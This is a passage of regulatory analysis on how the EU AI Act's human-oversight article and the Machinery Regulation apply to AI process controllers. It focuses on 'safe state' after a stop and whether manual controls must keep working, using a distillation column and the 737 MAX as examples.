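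Article 14 may not apply to many energy-saving controllers. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, concludes that systems used only for optimisation don't qualify unless their failure creates a health or safety risk. An office cooling optimiser with conventional limits beneath it probably falls outside the definition. A controller that sets valves on a column of flammable liquid is harder to classify. Its maker could argue that the interlocks prevent any danger, but that argument holds only if the interlocks work independently of the controller.

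The main requirements for AI built into machinery will come through the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act. The European Union has told the Commission to add rules to the regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendments, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, which is fair as long as the Commission carries over the oversight duties in full. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the regulation yet, but that its essential safety requirements still apply.

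The EU Machinery Regulation, which as adopted applies from January 2027, requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space. It must also be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe. The regulation also has a section on the failure of a power supply or communication network, which matters for a machine that takes commands from the cloud.

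### Do manual controls have to survive the stop?

Neither law expressly requires manual controls to keep working after someone stops the AI. Article 14 treats overriding the output and stopping the system as separate abilities, but its two clauses don't prohibit an arrangement like the 737 MAX's, which provides both and disables the override when someone uses the stop.

The main protection in the law is the phrase "safe state". If a plant is dangerous when uncontrolled, a stop that removes every control does not leave it in a safe state. The designer of a distillation column could comply by keeping the valves under conventional or manual control after a stop, or by having the stop shut the column down safely. Both options satisfy the law equally, but a shutdown interrupts production and may discourage operators from pressing the button.

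It is also unclear whether the safe state covers only the AI system or also the equipment it controls. Article 14 refers to the AI system, and a learned controller that no longer sends commands has halted. But if it left a valve 95 percent open, the plant may be heading for an accident. The sensible reading is that the safe state includes the equipment, because halting the software does little good if the plant stays dangerous. Technical standards could settle the point, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* reported that they were still in development.

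The Machinery Regulation's requirement that correction be possible "at all times" comes closer to protecting the manual controls, since it presumably covers the time after a stop. But a manufacturer could argue that an engineer's software update counts as correction, and an update wouldn't help an operator who is watching the level rise. The Commission could close this gap by using the rules due by August 2028 to require that manual controls still work after the AI is stopped, on any machine that isn't safe at rest.
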